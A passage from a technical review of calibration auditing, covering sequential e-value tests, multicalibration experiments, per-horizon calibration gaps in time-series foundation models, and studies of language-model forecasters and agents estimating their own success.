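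so the auditor cannot expect to profit. A result called Ville's inequality adds that the capital will ever reach 1/δ with probability at most δ. At δ = 0.05, the auditor can check after every outcome and reject calibration as soon as the capital reaches 20.

Suppose the forecasts are 10%, but the true rate is 20% and the auditor bets on 20%. Each harm doubles the capital, and each harmless case reduces it by a ninth. The capital grows by about 4.5% per case in the long run, and typically reaches 20 after about 67 cases. If 60 strata share the permitted error, the threshold in each rises from 20 to 1,200, and reaching it typically takes about 160 cases.

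This works when each outcome is known before the next forecast. With a horizon of *h* periods, several bets are open at once. Arnold and colleagues divide the forecasts into *h* interleaved series. At a horizon of 30 days, one series contains the forecasts from days 1, 31, 61 and so on, and the next contains those from days 2, 32 and 62. Within a series, each outcome is known when the next forecast is made, so the multipliers can be combined as before. The test then averages the capital of the *h* series:

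$$e_T = \frac{1}{h}\sum_{k=1}^{h}\ \prod_{i \in I_k(T)} E_i,$$

where $E_i$ is the multiplier that becomes known at time *i*, and $I_k(T)$ contains the times in series *k* up to *T*.

At a date fixed in advance, this average is a valid e-value. Stopping at any time is no longer safe, because the auditor learns something about the open bets before they settle. After 25 quiet days, for example, a bet on a crash within 30 days will probably lose. An auditor who stops at that point keeps the current capital and avoids the likely loss. Arnold and colleagues offer two remedies. The auditor can include the next *h* − 1 multipliers after deciding to stop, or can stop immediately but use the higher threshold

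$$\frac{e \ln h}{\delta},$$

where *e* is about 2.718 and *h* is greater than 1. At δ = 0.05 and a horizon of 30, the threshold is about 185, compared with 20 at a horizon of 1.

Allen, Ziegel and Ginsbourger (2023), in *Assessing the calibration of multivariate probabilistic forecasts*, applied this threshold to five-day forecasts of wind speed over central Europe. They ran three tests, so they multiplied the threshold by three, to about 263. Each test examined one feature of the wind map, such as how much speeds varied across it. All three forecasting methods passed the test for variation but failed the one for dependence between neighbouring locations. Plotting the capital over time also shows when miscalibration occurred, because the capital rises during a long spell of one-sided errors even if opposite errors offset them over the year.

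A long horizon raises the threshold and also lengthens the wait to reach it. In the earlier example, with forecasts of 10% and a true rate of 20%, a typical series needs about 118 bets to reach 185. At a horizon of 30 days, each series gets about 12 bets a year, so this would take nearly ten years. An auditor can shorten the wait by following many independent systems or markets at once, if their calibration is similar enough to test together.

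## Experiments with recalibration across groups and horizons

Correcting every stratum separately takes a lot of data. Fitting a single calibration map to the pooled record takes much less, so it is useful to know how often that map also corrects the strata. A pooled map could not correct them in the example of the 1,000 actions, because every action had the same score. Scores in real data vary, and researchers have tested pooled maps on such data, both for groups of cases and for forecast horizons.

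### Groups in tables, text and images

Hansen, Devic and colleagues (2024), in *When is Multicalibration Post-Processing Necessary?*, ran the first large comparison for groups. They used nine data sets: five tables of personal or financial records, two collections of text and two of images. In each they defined 10 to 20 overlapping groups, such as married people over 60, or online comments that mention Muslims. They compared three treatments:

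1. Train a model and leave its probabilities alone.
2. Train it on part of the data, then fit an ordinary calibration map, such as isotonic regression, on the rest.
3. Train it on part of the data, then run a multicalibration algorithm on the rest. This was either the audit-and-correct loop of Hébert-Johnson and colleagues or a newer family of algorithms.

The team ran the multicalibration algorithms more than 45,000 times with different settings. They mainly measured the calibration error of the worst group, using a smoothed version of ECE that doesn't need bins. The table gives this error in percentage points for a medical survey of about 10,000 people. For the loop, it uses the settings that did best on separate validation data.

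| Model | No correction | Isotonic regression | Audit-and-correct loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network | 8.6 | 8.9 | 10.4 |
| Logistic regression | 8.3 | 9.7 | 10.4 |
| Decision tree | 16.6 | 18.6 | 10.4 |
| Naive Bayes | 28.7 | 12.2 | 10.4 |

The neural network and the logistic regression were already well calibrated overall, with errors of 2.4 and 2.2 points, and neither correction improved their worst group. Naive Bayes, a simple model that treats all features as independent, had an overall error of 16.4 points. Isotonic regression removed most of that error and most of the error in the worst group. Correcting the decision tree required the multicalibration loop because isotonic regression was not enough. Results on the other tabular datasets were mostly similar, although on mortgage applications multicalibration reduced the worst-group error of well-performing models by 3 to 7 points.

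The neural network's error in its worst group was more than three times its overall error, and the loop failed to reduce it, so these results don't show that the groups were calibrated. Part of the worst group's error may be due to chance, because the team allowed groups as small as 0.5% of the data, or about 50 people in this survey.

The loop also produced the same error, 10.4 points, and the same accuracy, 83.5%, whichever model it started from. The team allowed up to 100% of the data to be reserved for correction, so the best setting probably gave the loop all the data and left none to train the model. The loop would then have built a forecaster from scratch. The neural network's accuracy fell from 86.4% to 83.5%.

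The loop reduced the worst-group error in five of six experiments on text and images, in one case from 7 points to 2. Isotonic regression reduced it in four. The table shows two of the text experiments.

| | No correction | Isotonic regression | Audit-and-correct loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic comments, overall error | 2.1 | 0.5 | 1.3 |
| Toxic comments, worst group | 6.0 | 3.2 | 4.3 |
| Product reviews, overall error | 3.9 | 0.7 | 1.5 |
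| Product reviews, worst group | 9.4 | 7.8 | 4.7 |

For toxic comments, correcting the average also worked better for correcting the groups. For product reviews, isotonic regression removed 82% of the overall error but only 17% of the worst group's, so checking only the overall error would have made the problem look solved. Hansen and colleagues recommend trying an ordinary recalibration map first, since it is fast and needs no tuning, and then checking whether the worst group's error is acceptable.

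The loop needs tuning and data that wasn't used to train the model. When the team ran it on the training data instead of separate data, the worst-group error for predictions of credit default was 5 to 10 points higher for many models.

### MCGrad and the limits of the older methods

One weakness of the older algorithms is that they repeatedly round forecasts to a limited set of values so they can compare cases with the same forecast. *Augmented Feature Boosting for Multicalibration* (2026) describes this as one reason the algorithms are hard to make useful. *Discretization-free Multicalibration through Loss Minimization over Tree Ensembles* (2025) avoids rounding by fitting many small decision trees. Its experiments include text and images because Hansen and colleagues had found so little effect in tabular data.

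*MCGrad* (Tax, Haimovich and colleagues, 2025) extended the idea at Meta. This method also needs no list of groups. It gives the trees every feature of a case plus the model's current forecast, so they can find regions where the forecasts are wrong, such as "users in one country with forecasts above 80%". Like the audit-and-correct loop, it repeats with the new forecasts, and it stops when the loss on held-out data no longer falls. If even the first round doesn't help, it leaves the model unchanged. With only one round, the worst-group error more than doubled on six of 11 public data sets.

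The team compared methods on those 11 sets, starting from a logistic regression each time. They measured the worst-group error over a large collection of automatically generated groups and again over a short list of groups chosen in advance.

| Method | Average reduction, generated groups | Average reduction, listed groups |
|---|---|---|
| MCGrad | 56.1% | 54% |
| Discretization-free trees | 11.9% | 51% |
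| Isotonic regression | 9.6% | 16% |
| Audit-and-correct loop | 1.4% | 36% |

Isotonic regression had the best overall calibration of all the methods. It reduced the average overall error by about two-thirds, but reduced the error within groups far less.

The loop's poor result on generated groups fits the earlier finding that it rarely helps on tabular data. But MCGrad's result shows that there was group error left to correct. Some of MCGrad's gain probably came from better prediction in general, because trees can represent many patterns that a logistic regression cannot. MCGrad lowered the log loss, a penalty for giving low probabilities to what happened, by 10.4% on average. A fairer test of recalibration would start from a model that already uses trees.

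In live tests on Meta's production systems, Tax and colleagues compared 27 boosted-tree models corrected with Platt scaling against versions that used MCGrad. The MCGrad version was significantly better for 24 of them. On another 120 models, ECE fell for 86%, with a median reduction of 54%, but rose by at least 7.6% for the worst-affected tenth. The team examined a sample of the failures and traced most to mistakes in setting up the data, such as using training and test sets from clearly different populations. Meta was evaluating its own method, and the production figures measure overall performance, so they don't show how much calibration improved within groups.

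The error measure in the public tests divides each group's largest accumulated gap between forecasts and outcomes by the size expected from chance. This measures the strength of the evidence for miscalibration, so a small bias in a large group can score higher than a large bias in a small one. An operator worried about a few irreversible actions would also want the gap in percentage points.

### How a quantile forecast states a probability

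The experiments on horizons use time-series foundation models, which are large models trained on many kinds of numerical series, such as traffic counts and electricity demand, that can forecast a new series without further training. Many predict quantiles. For example, if a model's 90% quantile for tomorrow's electricity demand is 500 megawatts, it predicts a 90% chance that demand will be at most 500 megawatts. The probability is chosen in advance and the model predicts the threshold, whereas an ordinary probability forecast predicts how likely a given event is.

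The calibration condition is the same, with *Y* = 1 if the outcome is at or below the predicted quantile. The quantile's coverage is the share of cases in which this happens, and it should be 90% for a 90% quantile.

*Evaluating Uncertainty Calibration in Probabilistic Time Series Foundation Models* (2026) uses coverage to separate errors that pooling combines. Write $c_h(\tau)$ for the coverage of the τ-quantile at horizon *h*, with *H* horizons and *Q* quantile levels. The pooled error averages coverage over all horizons before comparing it with τ:

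$$E_{\text{pool}} = \frac{1}{Q}\sum_{\tau}\Bigl|\frac{1}{H}\sum_{h}\bigl(c_h(\tau)-\tau\bigr)\Bigr|.$$

The per-horizon error makes the comparison at each horizon first, then averages the gaps:

$$E_{\text{hor}} = \frac{1}{QH}\sum_{\tau}\sum_{h}\bigl|c_h(\tau)-\tau\bigr|.$$

The quantile-conditioned error also separates forecasts by the value predicted. With $\hat q_{h,\tau}$ for the predicted quantile, it is

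$$E_{\text{cond}} = \frac{1}{QH}\sum_{\tau}\sum_{h} E\Bigl[\bigl|P(Y_h \le \hat q_{h,\tau} \mid \hat q_{h,\tau}) - \tau\bigr|\Bigr],$$

where $Y_h$ is the outcome at horizon *h*. This error is large if, for example, the 90% quantiles cover 98% of outcomes when the model predicts low demand and 82% when it predicts high demand.

The three errors always have the same order,

$$E_{\text{pool}} \le E_{\text{hor}} \le E_{\text{cond}},$$

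by the argument that put overall ECE below the average error within strata. The **horizon gap** is $E_{\text{hor}} - E_{\text{pool}}$, the amount of error hidden by pooling horizons.

### Why one map cannot correct every horizon

The usual correction relabels the predicted quantiles. If only 80% of past outcomes fell below the predicted 90% quantiles, the correction treats those as 80% quantiles, and a user who wants 90% coverage uses a higher predicted quantile. The same relabeling applies at every horizon.

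Suppose a model forecasts two horizons, and its 90% quantiles cover 95% of outcomes at the first and 85% at the second. The average coverage is 90%, so the pooled error is 0, but the per-horizon error and the horizon gap are both 5 points.

A higher quantile cannot reduce coverage at either horizon, so the first would still cover at least 95%, an error of at least 5 points. Even if the second reached exactly 90%, the average error would be at least 2.5 points. A lower quantile leaves the second horizon with an error of at least 5 points, so the average again cannot fall below 2.5.

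The general proof takes the same steps. At one level τ, let $S^+$ be the sum of the coverage errors at horizons where coverage is too high, and $S^-$ the sum of their sizes where it is too low. The contribution to the horizon gap is

$$\frac{S^+ + S^- - |S^+ - S^-|}{H} = \frac{2\min(S^+, S^-)}{H}.$$

A map that moves to a higher quantile leaves a total error of at least $S^+$, and one that moves to a lower quantile leaves at least $S^-$. The average error is therefore at least $\min(S^+, S^-)/H$, which is half the gap. Averaging over levels gives the theorem that no single map can bring the per-horizon error below half the original horizon gap.

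In practice, the average error is usually above this minimum. In the example, it falls to 2.5 points only if coverage rises by 5 points at the second horizon and does not change at the first. If both rise by 2 points, to 97% and 87%, the errors are 7 and 3 points, and their average is still 5. Two separate maps could reduce both errors to 0, given enough data at each horizon.

The same paper proves that a single map can always reduce the pooled error to 0 if pooled coverage changes smoothly with the quantile level. But it also constructs cases in which every such map raises the stricter, quantile-conditioned error by almost 50 points.

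### What 14 foundation models did

The paper that presents the theorem tests 14 models on 55 dataset configurations, each a data set at a particular sampling frequency, from areas including energy, traffic, weather, health and sales. It uses nine quantile levels, from 10% to 90%, and does not train any model further on these data. The table gives average errors in percentage points for five of the models.

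| Model | Pooled error | Per-horizon error | Quantile-conditioned error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moirai-Large | 4.8 | 7.8 | 12.3 |
| TiRex | 5.0 | 8.0 | 11.6 |
| Chronos-2 | 6.4 | 9.2 | 12.3 |
| Chronos-T5-Base | 10.2 | 12.4 | 14.9 |
| Sundial-Base | 14.7 | 16.8 | 19.6 |

The models' ranking depends on the measure. Moirai-Large had the lowest pooled error of all 14 models, while TiRex had the lowest quantile-conditioned error. Sundial was badly miscalibrated on every measure, and its 80% intervals covered only 40% of outcomes.

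On average, the per-horizon error was 40% larger than the pooled error. It was larger in 98% of the 770 pairs of model and configuration, but that percentage is weaker evidence, because the per-horizon error can never be lower than the pooled error and chance differences between horizons are usually enough to make it higher.

To allow for chance, the team resampled whole series and calculated the horizon gaps that would appear if coverage were the same at every horizon. The observed gap was significantly larger in 82% of the 686 testable pairs, compared with about 5% expected by chance. The difference between the quantile-conditioned and per-horizon errors was significant in 65%.

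Across 21 configurations with tasks of three lengths, the horizon gap rose from 1.7 points for tasks averaging 49 steps to 4.7 points for tasks averaging 737. The gap widened because the per-horizon error rose from 7.3 to 14.4 points, while the pooled error rose only from 5.6 to 9.7.

Errors at different horizons cancelled most clearly in a small Moirai model's forecasts of hourly traffic speeds in Seattle. Its pooled error was only 0.8 points, but its per-horizon error was 9.8 points, and coverage at some horizons was off by as much as 38 points. The errors rose and fell with the hour of the day being forecast. A recalibration map fitted separately to each horizon might therefore work only if forecasts always start at the same hour, because a 12-hour forecast issued at midnight is for noon, while one issued at noon is for midnight.

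Errors in high and low predictions also cancelled each other out. When the same model predicted peaks in air pollution, more than a quarter of outcomes fell below its 10% quantile. Forecasts in the other case studies also tended to be too extreme in both directions.

### Correcting the future with the past

The team tested recalibration on the 42 configurations with at least 50 forecast windows, where a window is one stretch of future values to predict. They fitted each map on the earliest 20% of windows in every series and tested it on the later ones, then repeated the experiment with a random 20% of windows. The table shows the results for isotonic regression.

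| | Map fitted on earliest 20% | Map fitted on random 20% |
|---|---|---|
| Change in pooled error | −37% | −67% |
| Change in per-horizon error | −19% | −35% |
| Change in quantile-conditioned error | −15% | −24% |
| Pairs whose per-horizon error fell | 62% | 80% |

The random split made the correction look much better than it would be in use. It mixes the windows in time, so the map is fitted to windows from both before and after those it corrects, whereas a forecaster in operation has only past windows. The chronological figures may also be somewhat too favorable, because 11 of the 42 configurations had only one window per series. For those, the team had to hold out a random 20% of the series instead, which tests whether a map works on other series but not whether it keeps working over time.

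The models rank in the same order by gain in both columns. The map reduced the pooled error more than the per-horizon error, where its benefit was roughly half as large. Models whose quantiles were wrong in the same direction nearly everywhere gained most. For Chronos-T5-Base, the pooled error fell by 62% and the per-horizon error by 39%. For Moirai-Large, they fell by 12% and 0.5%. In the Seattle example, recalibration raised the per-horizon error on the later windows from 10.5 to 11.7 points.

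The choice of recalibration method made little difference. Picking the best of four methods for each pair after seeing the test results would have lowered the per-horizon error in 63% of pairs, compared with 62% for isotonic regression alone.

The horizon gap grew by 24% under the chronological split, but the gap can grow without the map making any horizon worse. Suppose 90% quantiles cover 75% of outcomes at one horizon and 85% at another. Both coverages are too low, so the pooled error and the average per-horizon error are both 10 points and the gap is 0. A map that raises both coverages by 10 points produces 85% and 95%. The pooled error falls to 0 and the average per-horizon error to 5, so the gap grows to 5. The coverages differ by 10 points before and after, but the difference only adds to the gap when the errors have opposite signs. An auditor should therefore recalculate the gap after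 recalibration, since a small gap beforehand doesn't show that one map will be enough.

A recalibration map can also fail at quantile levels outside the range on which it was fitted, including the extreme levels that describe rare outcomes. In a test with four models, the team fitted isotonic regression on levels from 10% to 90% and applied it to the 1% and 99% quantiles. The errors at those two levels rose from 7.7 to 10.3 points and from 5.3 to 10.6 points. Platt scaling, whose curve continues beyond the fitted range, reduced the errors to 3.9 and 2.7. When the fitting data included the extreme levels, isotonic regression reduced them further, to 1.9 and 1.7.

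Each of the four recalibration methods applied a single map to all 48 horizons. The experiment confirms that a single map leaves much of the error in place, but it doesn't show how well a separate map for each horizon would work. Each separate map would be fitted to a forty-eighth of the forecasts.

### Forecasts built from earlier forecasts

A model's errors at long horizons also depend on how many steps it predicts at a time. Many foundation models predict a fixed number of steps in one pass. To go further, they add their own predictions to the input as if they were data and run again, a procedure called autoregressive forecasting. Adler, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Accuracy*, describe three versions of it:

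- The model adds only its mean or median prediction to the input. This requires one forecast per step, but the next pass ignores the uncertainty in the previous one.
- The model continues separately from each predicted quantile, which takes as many forecasts per step as there are quantiles.
- The model draws many random paths, each continuing from its own sampled values. This usually takes the most computation.

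A random walk shows how much the first version can distort a probability. Suppose a quantity changes each hour by an independent, normally distributed amount with mean zero, and a model is given the exact distribution. After 64 hours, the standard deviation is 8 times that of a single step. If the model predicts all 64 hours in one pass, its 80% interval covers 80% of outcomes. If it predicts 16 hours per pass and appends the median to its input each time, its last interval reflects only 16 hours of uncertainty and covers 48%. At one hour per pass, coverage falls to 13%. The horizon is 64 hours in all three cases, so an audit should record the number of steps per pass as well as the horizon.

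Real models can do better than this. Adler and colleagues tested five foundation models and two older methods on six data sets, including hourly counts of reviews, blood glucose and daily crime. The foundation models were generally better calibrated than the older methods, and were not consistently overconfident or underconfident. Their errors were mostly near or below 5 points, except on patent data, where every method did badly. Calibration worsened as the forecast horizon grew, but on three data sets the errors stayed near or below 5 points even 64 steps ahead.

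This result conflicts less with the per-horizon findings than it first appears to, because Adler and colleagues averaged coverage over prediction steps. The later team used the same measure for its pooled error. TiRex and Chronos-Bolt-Base, two models from families that appear in both studies, also had pooled errors of about 5 points in the later tests, but their per-horizon error was about 8 points.

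### Why groups and horizons may differ

Correcting the average was sometimes enough for groups, but it usually left most of the per-horizon error. One likely reason is that a single map can correct groups by different amounts but can't do the same for horizons. A classifier's map acts on scores, and groups with different risks tend to receive different scores. Quantile levels are the same at every horizon, so a map that changes the 90% level for tomorrow's forecast makes the same change for next month's.

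The models also differed in their training. Hansen and colleagues trained most of their models on data from the same population as the test cases. Minimising loss on such data already pushes a model to remove any error that its features reveal, including errors tied to a group. The foundation models had no training on the series they forecast, so nothing had corrected their errors on those series at particular horizons.

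The map for horizons also had to work on later data, but this is only part of the explanation. Under the random split, which largely removes that difficulty, the per-horizon error still fell by only 35%, while the pooled error fell by 67%.

The measures also differ: one set of experiments reports the result for the worst group, and the other reports an average over horizons. Neither set varied these factors one at a time, so their relative importance is unknown. An agent's forecasts of harm share features with both. They are probabilities of yes-or-no events, so a pooled map could correct short and long horizons differently if the scores at those horizons differ. But they may also concern unfamiliar tasks many steps ahead, where the foundation models did worst.

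## Tests of language models as forecasters and agents

Language models now forecast public events from news reports, and agents built on them can estimate how likely they are to finish a task. Researchers have tested some of these probabilities by forecast horizon. In studies of actions and consequences, they have mostly tested agents' decisions instead, which can be poor even when the probabilities are sound.

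### Public events and the time left before they resolve

*LLM-as-a-Prophet* (Yang, Mahns and colleagues, 2025) introduced Prophet Arena, an ongoing test that takes its questions from Kalshi, an exchange where people bet on events. A contract there pays $1 if, for example, a certain team wins a championship, so its price serves as the market's probability. The researchers gave 23 language models the same news reports and current prices and asked each for probabilities. The published results cover 1,367 events that resolved before 11 October 2025, about three-quarters of them in sport.

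Each new forecast is made halfway between the last one and the event's close. An event first forecast 16 days ahead is forecast again at 8, 4, 2 and 1 days, and so on down to a minimum gap. Brier scores improved as the close approached, for both the models and the market. Several leading models beat the market well before the close, but market prices reflected late news faster and were more accurate near the end.

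A worse Brier score at a long horizon does not necessarily mean worse calibration. Write *m*(*p*) for the true frequency of the event among cases with forecast *p*. The expected Brier score then splits into two parts:

$$E\bigl[(Y-p)^2\bigr] = E\bigl[(m(p)-p)^2\bigr] + E\bigl[m(p)\,(1-m(p))\bigr].$$

The Brier score is the sum of the squared calibration error and a second term, which is small when the forecasts separate likely events from unlikely ones. Suppose a forecaster gives probabilities of 5% or 95% an hour before a question closes and 40% or 60% a month before, and is perfectly calibrated both times. The calibration error is zero at both horizons, but the Brier score is 0.0475 at the short one and 0.24 at the long one.

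Yang and colleagues plot Brier scores by horizon, but their main calibration figures pool all horizons. Their results therefore show that accuracy falls at longer horizons, but do not show whether calibration does too. The next table gives the pooled figures for five of the models and the market, excluding forecasts from the last three hours, when access to breaking news matters most.

| Forecaster | Brier score | ECE, points |
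|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.184 | 4.2 |
| Market | 0.187 | 6.9 |
| Grok 4 | 0.189 | 4.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.194 | 4.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.197 | 6.7 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.219 | 6.0 |

The market came second on the Brier score and last on calibration, while Claude Sonnet 4 had the best calibration but only the fourth-best Brier score. (The Brier scores have margins of error of 0.005 to 0.008, so several of the differences may be due to chance.)

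Because the models saw the market prices, some of their skill may come from those prices. In an experiment on 100 events, models with prices but no news had only slightly worse average Brier scores than models with both. Yang and colleagues also found that most models gave lower probabilities than the market to contracts that later paid out, which they describe as conservatism. However, this comparison includes only contracts that paid out, so it cannot show that the models' probabilities were too low.

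### Overconfidence at 7, 30 and 60 days

Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *LEAP*, came closer to measuring calibration by horizon. They compared two ways of turning the same evidence into a forecast. In the usual one, a language model reads all the evidence in one pass and writes down its probabilities. Their own method, LEAP, asks the model for smaller judgements:

1. Set a prior probability for each answer, using historical data or a model call that includes no evidence.
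2. Show the model one piece of evidence at a time and ask how strongly it supports or opposes each answer.
3. Convert each reply into a likelihood with a fixed table, and combine the likelihoods with the prior by Bayes' rule.

Suppose one of several possible answers has a prior of 30%, and a report strongly supports it. In the table, such a report is 0.85/0.15, or 5.7, times as likely if the answer is true as if it is false, which raises the probability to 71%. Counting a second article that repeats the report would raise it to 93%, so LEAP keeps one item per source. On a sample of 60 tasks, LEAP's ECE was 8.8 points with this rule and 15.8 without it. One-pass forecasting had an ECE of 18.4 points, or 15.1 when the model also received LEAP's prior.

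Chen and colleagues then divided the sample by forecast horizon. LEAP was 13.3 points less overconfident than one-pass forecasting at 7 days and 23.3 points less at 60 days. Their measure of overconfidence averages how far confidence exceeds accuracy and counts underconfidence as zero, so it cannot be negative. The one-pass forecasts must therefore have been overconfident by at least 13.3 points at 7 days and 23.3 points at 60 days.

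These are minimum values, so they don't prove that overconfidence grew with the horizon. One-pass overconfidence could have been 25 points at both horizons while LEAP's fell from 11.7 to 1.7. Chen and colleagues attribute the trend to the one-pass model continuing to assign a high probability to one answer as the evidence becomes less direct. That would explain why the difference between the methods widens, but confirming it requires knowing each method's overconfidence at each horizon.

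The sample is also small and covers a single model, GPT-5.4-mini. If the 60 tasks were split evenly, each horizon would have 20. An accuracy near 50% measured on 20 tasks has a standard error of 11 points, which is larger than the 10-point change in the difference between the methods. The sample mixes forecasts with factual questions that already had answers, for which a 60-day horizon has no clear meaning. On the tasks from a forecasting benchmark, ECE was 20.5 points for one-pass forecasting and 10.1 for LEAP.

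### An agent's confidence that it will succeed

For an agent, the forecast horizon can be the number of steps left in its task. Hathidara (2026), in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, trained an agent to give, with every action, the probability that its current attempt would succeed. The agent used Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, in three text simulations: household chores in ALFWorld, adventure games in TextWorld and online shopping in WebShop.

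Training rewarded a stated confidence *c* with 1 − (*c* − *Y*)², where *Y* is 1 if the attempt succeeded and 0 if it failed. When the true chance of success is *p*, the expected reward is highest at *c* = *p*, so overstating confidence lowers it. In live training, the agent made six attempts at each task, and each attempt's outcome was the label for all its steps.

In live ALFWorld tests on 128 tasks, expected calibration error over all steps fell from 42 points to between 5 and 12, depending on the version of the training. It stayed at 43 for a control agent rewarded only for success and for stating its confidence in the right format. About 20% of attempts succeeded both before and after training.

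Hathidara acknowledges that much of the improvement came from learning the base rate. Only 5.7% of the untrained agent's steps belonged to successful attempts, because failed attempts ran longer. The untrained agent's average confidence was 47.5%, and training lowered it to between 8% and 16%.

The share of steps that belonged to successful attempts ranged from 4.6% to 5.7% across the agents. Forecasting each agent's share at every step would give an ECE near zero and a Brier score between 0.044 and 0.054. The trained agents' Brier scores covered the same range, so over all steps these two measures provide no evidence that the agents could distinguish successful attempts from failed ones.

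The ranking of the four training versions also depends on the horizon. All four added a small bonus to the reward, which favoured confidence near 50% in two versions and confidence far from the average for the task in the other two. One version of each pair also gave successes and failures equal weight.

| Training | ECE, all steps | ECE, first three steps |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.9 | 27.7 |
| Bonus near 50% | 11.5 | 5.1 |
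| Bonus near 50%, equal weights | 11.4 | 5.4 |
| Bonus for spread | 5.4 | 11.6 |
| Bonus for spread, equal weights | 5.3 | 13.3 |

The agents with the bonus for spread had the lowest pooled error but the highest error of the four versions in the first three steps. Attempts that succeeded accounted for about 20% of those early steps but only about 5% of all steps. In the early steps, the agents with the bonus near 50% averaged 18% or 19% confidence, which was close, while those with the bonus for spread averaged 10% or 11%, which was too low. Over all steps, the agents with the bonus for spread averaged 8%, which was closer to the true rate than the other agents' 16%. An operator who chose an agent by its pooled ECE would get worse calibration at the start of a task, when stopping an attempt that will fail saves the most.

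The bonus near 50% also weakens the incentive for honesty. At the weight Hathidara used, an agent with a true 5% chance of success maximises the reward without equal weights by stating about 18%. This could explain some of the overconfidence at later steps.

### Step depth and task difficulty

To stop failing attempts, an operator needs confidence scores that distinguish them from successful ones. Hathidara measured this with AUROC, the probability that a random step from a successful attempt has a higher confidence score than a random step from a failed one, counting ties as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. The next table uses recorded attempts to compare the confidence scores with a predictor that used only step depth (the number of steps already taken) and the length of the agent's output.

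| Predictor | ALFWorld | TextWorld | WebShop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained confidence | 0.52 | 0.58 | 0.46 |
| Trained confidence | 0.68 | 0.72 | 0.85 |
| Step depth and output length | 0.79 | 0.86 | 0.80 |
| Trained confidence, adjusted for depth and length | 0.63 | 0.68 | 0.81 |

In two of the three environments, depth and length predicted success better than the trained agent's confidence did. The reason is that failures run longer, so a step late in an attempt usually belongs to a failure. A pooled score gives credit for recognising this, although by then the operator can see that the attempt is taking too long. Training did add some information, because the adjusted confidence still beat chance everywhere, whereas the untrained agent's adjusted confidence scored between 0.48 and 0.53. (The WebShop results rest on only about 20 successes.)

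Differences in task difficulty can also raise a pooled score. Suppose an agent attempts an easy task and a hard task ten times each. It succeeds eight times on the easy task, stating 80% confidence on every attempt, and twice on the hard task, stating 20% on every attempt. Across all 20 attempts, its confidence is perfectly calibrated and has an AUROC of 0.80. But its confidence can't be used to predict which two attempts at the easy task will fail, because it is the same for all ten.

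Hathidara therefore added three narrower comparisons:

- The between-task comparison replaces each confidence with the average for its task, so it measures only whether the agent knows which tasks are easier.
- The within-task comparison sets successful attempts against failed attempts at the same task, which removes differences in difficulty.
- The depth-matched comparison uses only steps with the same number from attempts at the same task.

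The depth-matched version matters because step depth remains a strong predictor within tasks. For the untrained agent in live ALFWorld, depth alone had a within-task AUROC of 0.75 over all steps, compared with 0.65 for confidence. Depth predicts almost nothing in the first three steps, so an improvement there must come from something else.

In those first three steps, training raised the pooled AUROC from 0.69 to between 0.74 and 0.79. Between-task AUROC rose from 0.83 to between 0.85 and 0.90, although only one version's gain was statistically clear. Within-task AUROC, which Hathidara had chosen in advance as the main test, started at 0.61 and ended between 0.59 and 0.66, with no detectable improvement in any version. The depth-matched comparison showed no clear change either.

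The agent therefore seems to have learned which tasks it tends to fail. It also recognised them sooner, as pooled AUROC at the first step rose from 0.56 to between 0.64 and 0.70. This signal could help an operator assign hard tasks to a person from the start. There is less evidence that the signal could show when an attempt at a manageable task is going wrong. The paired within-task comparisons covered only 7 to 13 tasks, so they could have missed a modest gain. Each version also had only one training run.

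Results were more favourable in live TextWorld tests, where within-task AUROC rose by 0.07 over the first three steps. However, a control experiment could not establish whether the calibration reward caused the gain. In an ALFWorld test with a 14-billion-parameter model, pooled AUROC rose by 0.03, which could be due to chance.

Success among the most confident tenth of early steps in ALFWorld rose from 49% to between 56% and 66%. An operator might want to let the agent continue alone in those cases. However, the highest confidence values were still too high across all steps, so calibration in those cases would need a separate check. The study also counts all failures the same, whether the agent ran out of steps or damaged something.

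### When decisions move and probabilities do not

An agent can give about the same probability in two situations and act differently in each. Aggarwal (2026), in *Calibrated Enough to Know, Not Calibrated to Act*, tested 12 leading models on questions that nobody can answer reliably, such as whether a share price will be higher in ten trading days. Each model could answer with a probability, search the web, or decline because the outcome was unpredictable.

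When shown only the question, the models chose to answer 6.5% of the time. When also shown a professional-looking panel of market indicators, they answered 54.0% of the time, but the probabilities they stated barely changed.

A separate experiment tested whether the information in the panel caused the change. The models answered 24.5% of the time without a panel, 37.6% with real data and 36.8% when Aggarwal had invented everything on the panel. The invented data therefore raised the rate by about 12 points, almost as much as the real data did. The 48-point increase came from the earlier comparison, which used real data.

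The models could usually recognise the problem when asked directly. When they first had to classify a question as knowable or not, they called it unknowable 90% of the time and then answered only 0.4% of those questions. The models also differed widely around the average. Three responded strongly to the panels, two responded weakly, four never answered and three answered regardless.

Aggarwal counted any answer as a commitment, even a 51% chance that the price would rise. If only probabilities at least 15 points from 50% count, the commitment rate with the full panel drops from 54.0% to 7.5%. Most of the answers were therefore close to 50%, which is roughly the correct forecast for such a question. A client who trades on every answer could still lose money.

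Selective calibration is difficult to audit with bare questions because the same model would accept different cases when it works with a dashboard. Training and the required answer format can also change which cases a model accepts. Aggarwal trained a model with 3 billion parameters to decline all the original unpredictable questions, but it started answering such questions again when the format left no room for reasoning.

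### The same chance of error at different stakes

Even with a correct probability of error, what an agent should do depends on the consequences of the error. In *When Is a Memory Safe Enough to Act On?*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) give the example of a delivery address that an agent stored 60 days ago. The agent might reasonably use it for routine documents but confirm it before sending something valuable.

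Suppose the address has a 28% chance of being wrong. Declining to ship costs 10 units, and a check that gives the right answer 90% of the time costs 2. The table shows the expected cost of each choice, assuming the agent makes the best decision after a check.

| Loss if the address is wrong | Ship now | Check first | Decline |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.4 | 3.4 | 10 |
| 50 | 14 | 6.6 | 10 |
| 500 | 140 | 12 | 10 |

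The best choice changes from shipping to checking to declining, although the chance of error is always 28%. In the last row, even an address that passes the check has a 4% chance of being wrong. Shipping would then carry an expected loss of 21, so the check cannot change the decision and isn't worth its cost. Wang and colleagues prove more generally that higher stakes can move the best choice through these three stages if the check is reliable enough and its cost is low enough.

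The AMV-Guard system estimates the chance that a memory is wrong from features such as its age, its source and its consistency with other memories. It corrects this estimate with a calibration map, weights it by the loss from the proposed action, and runs a check only if the result could change the decision.

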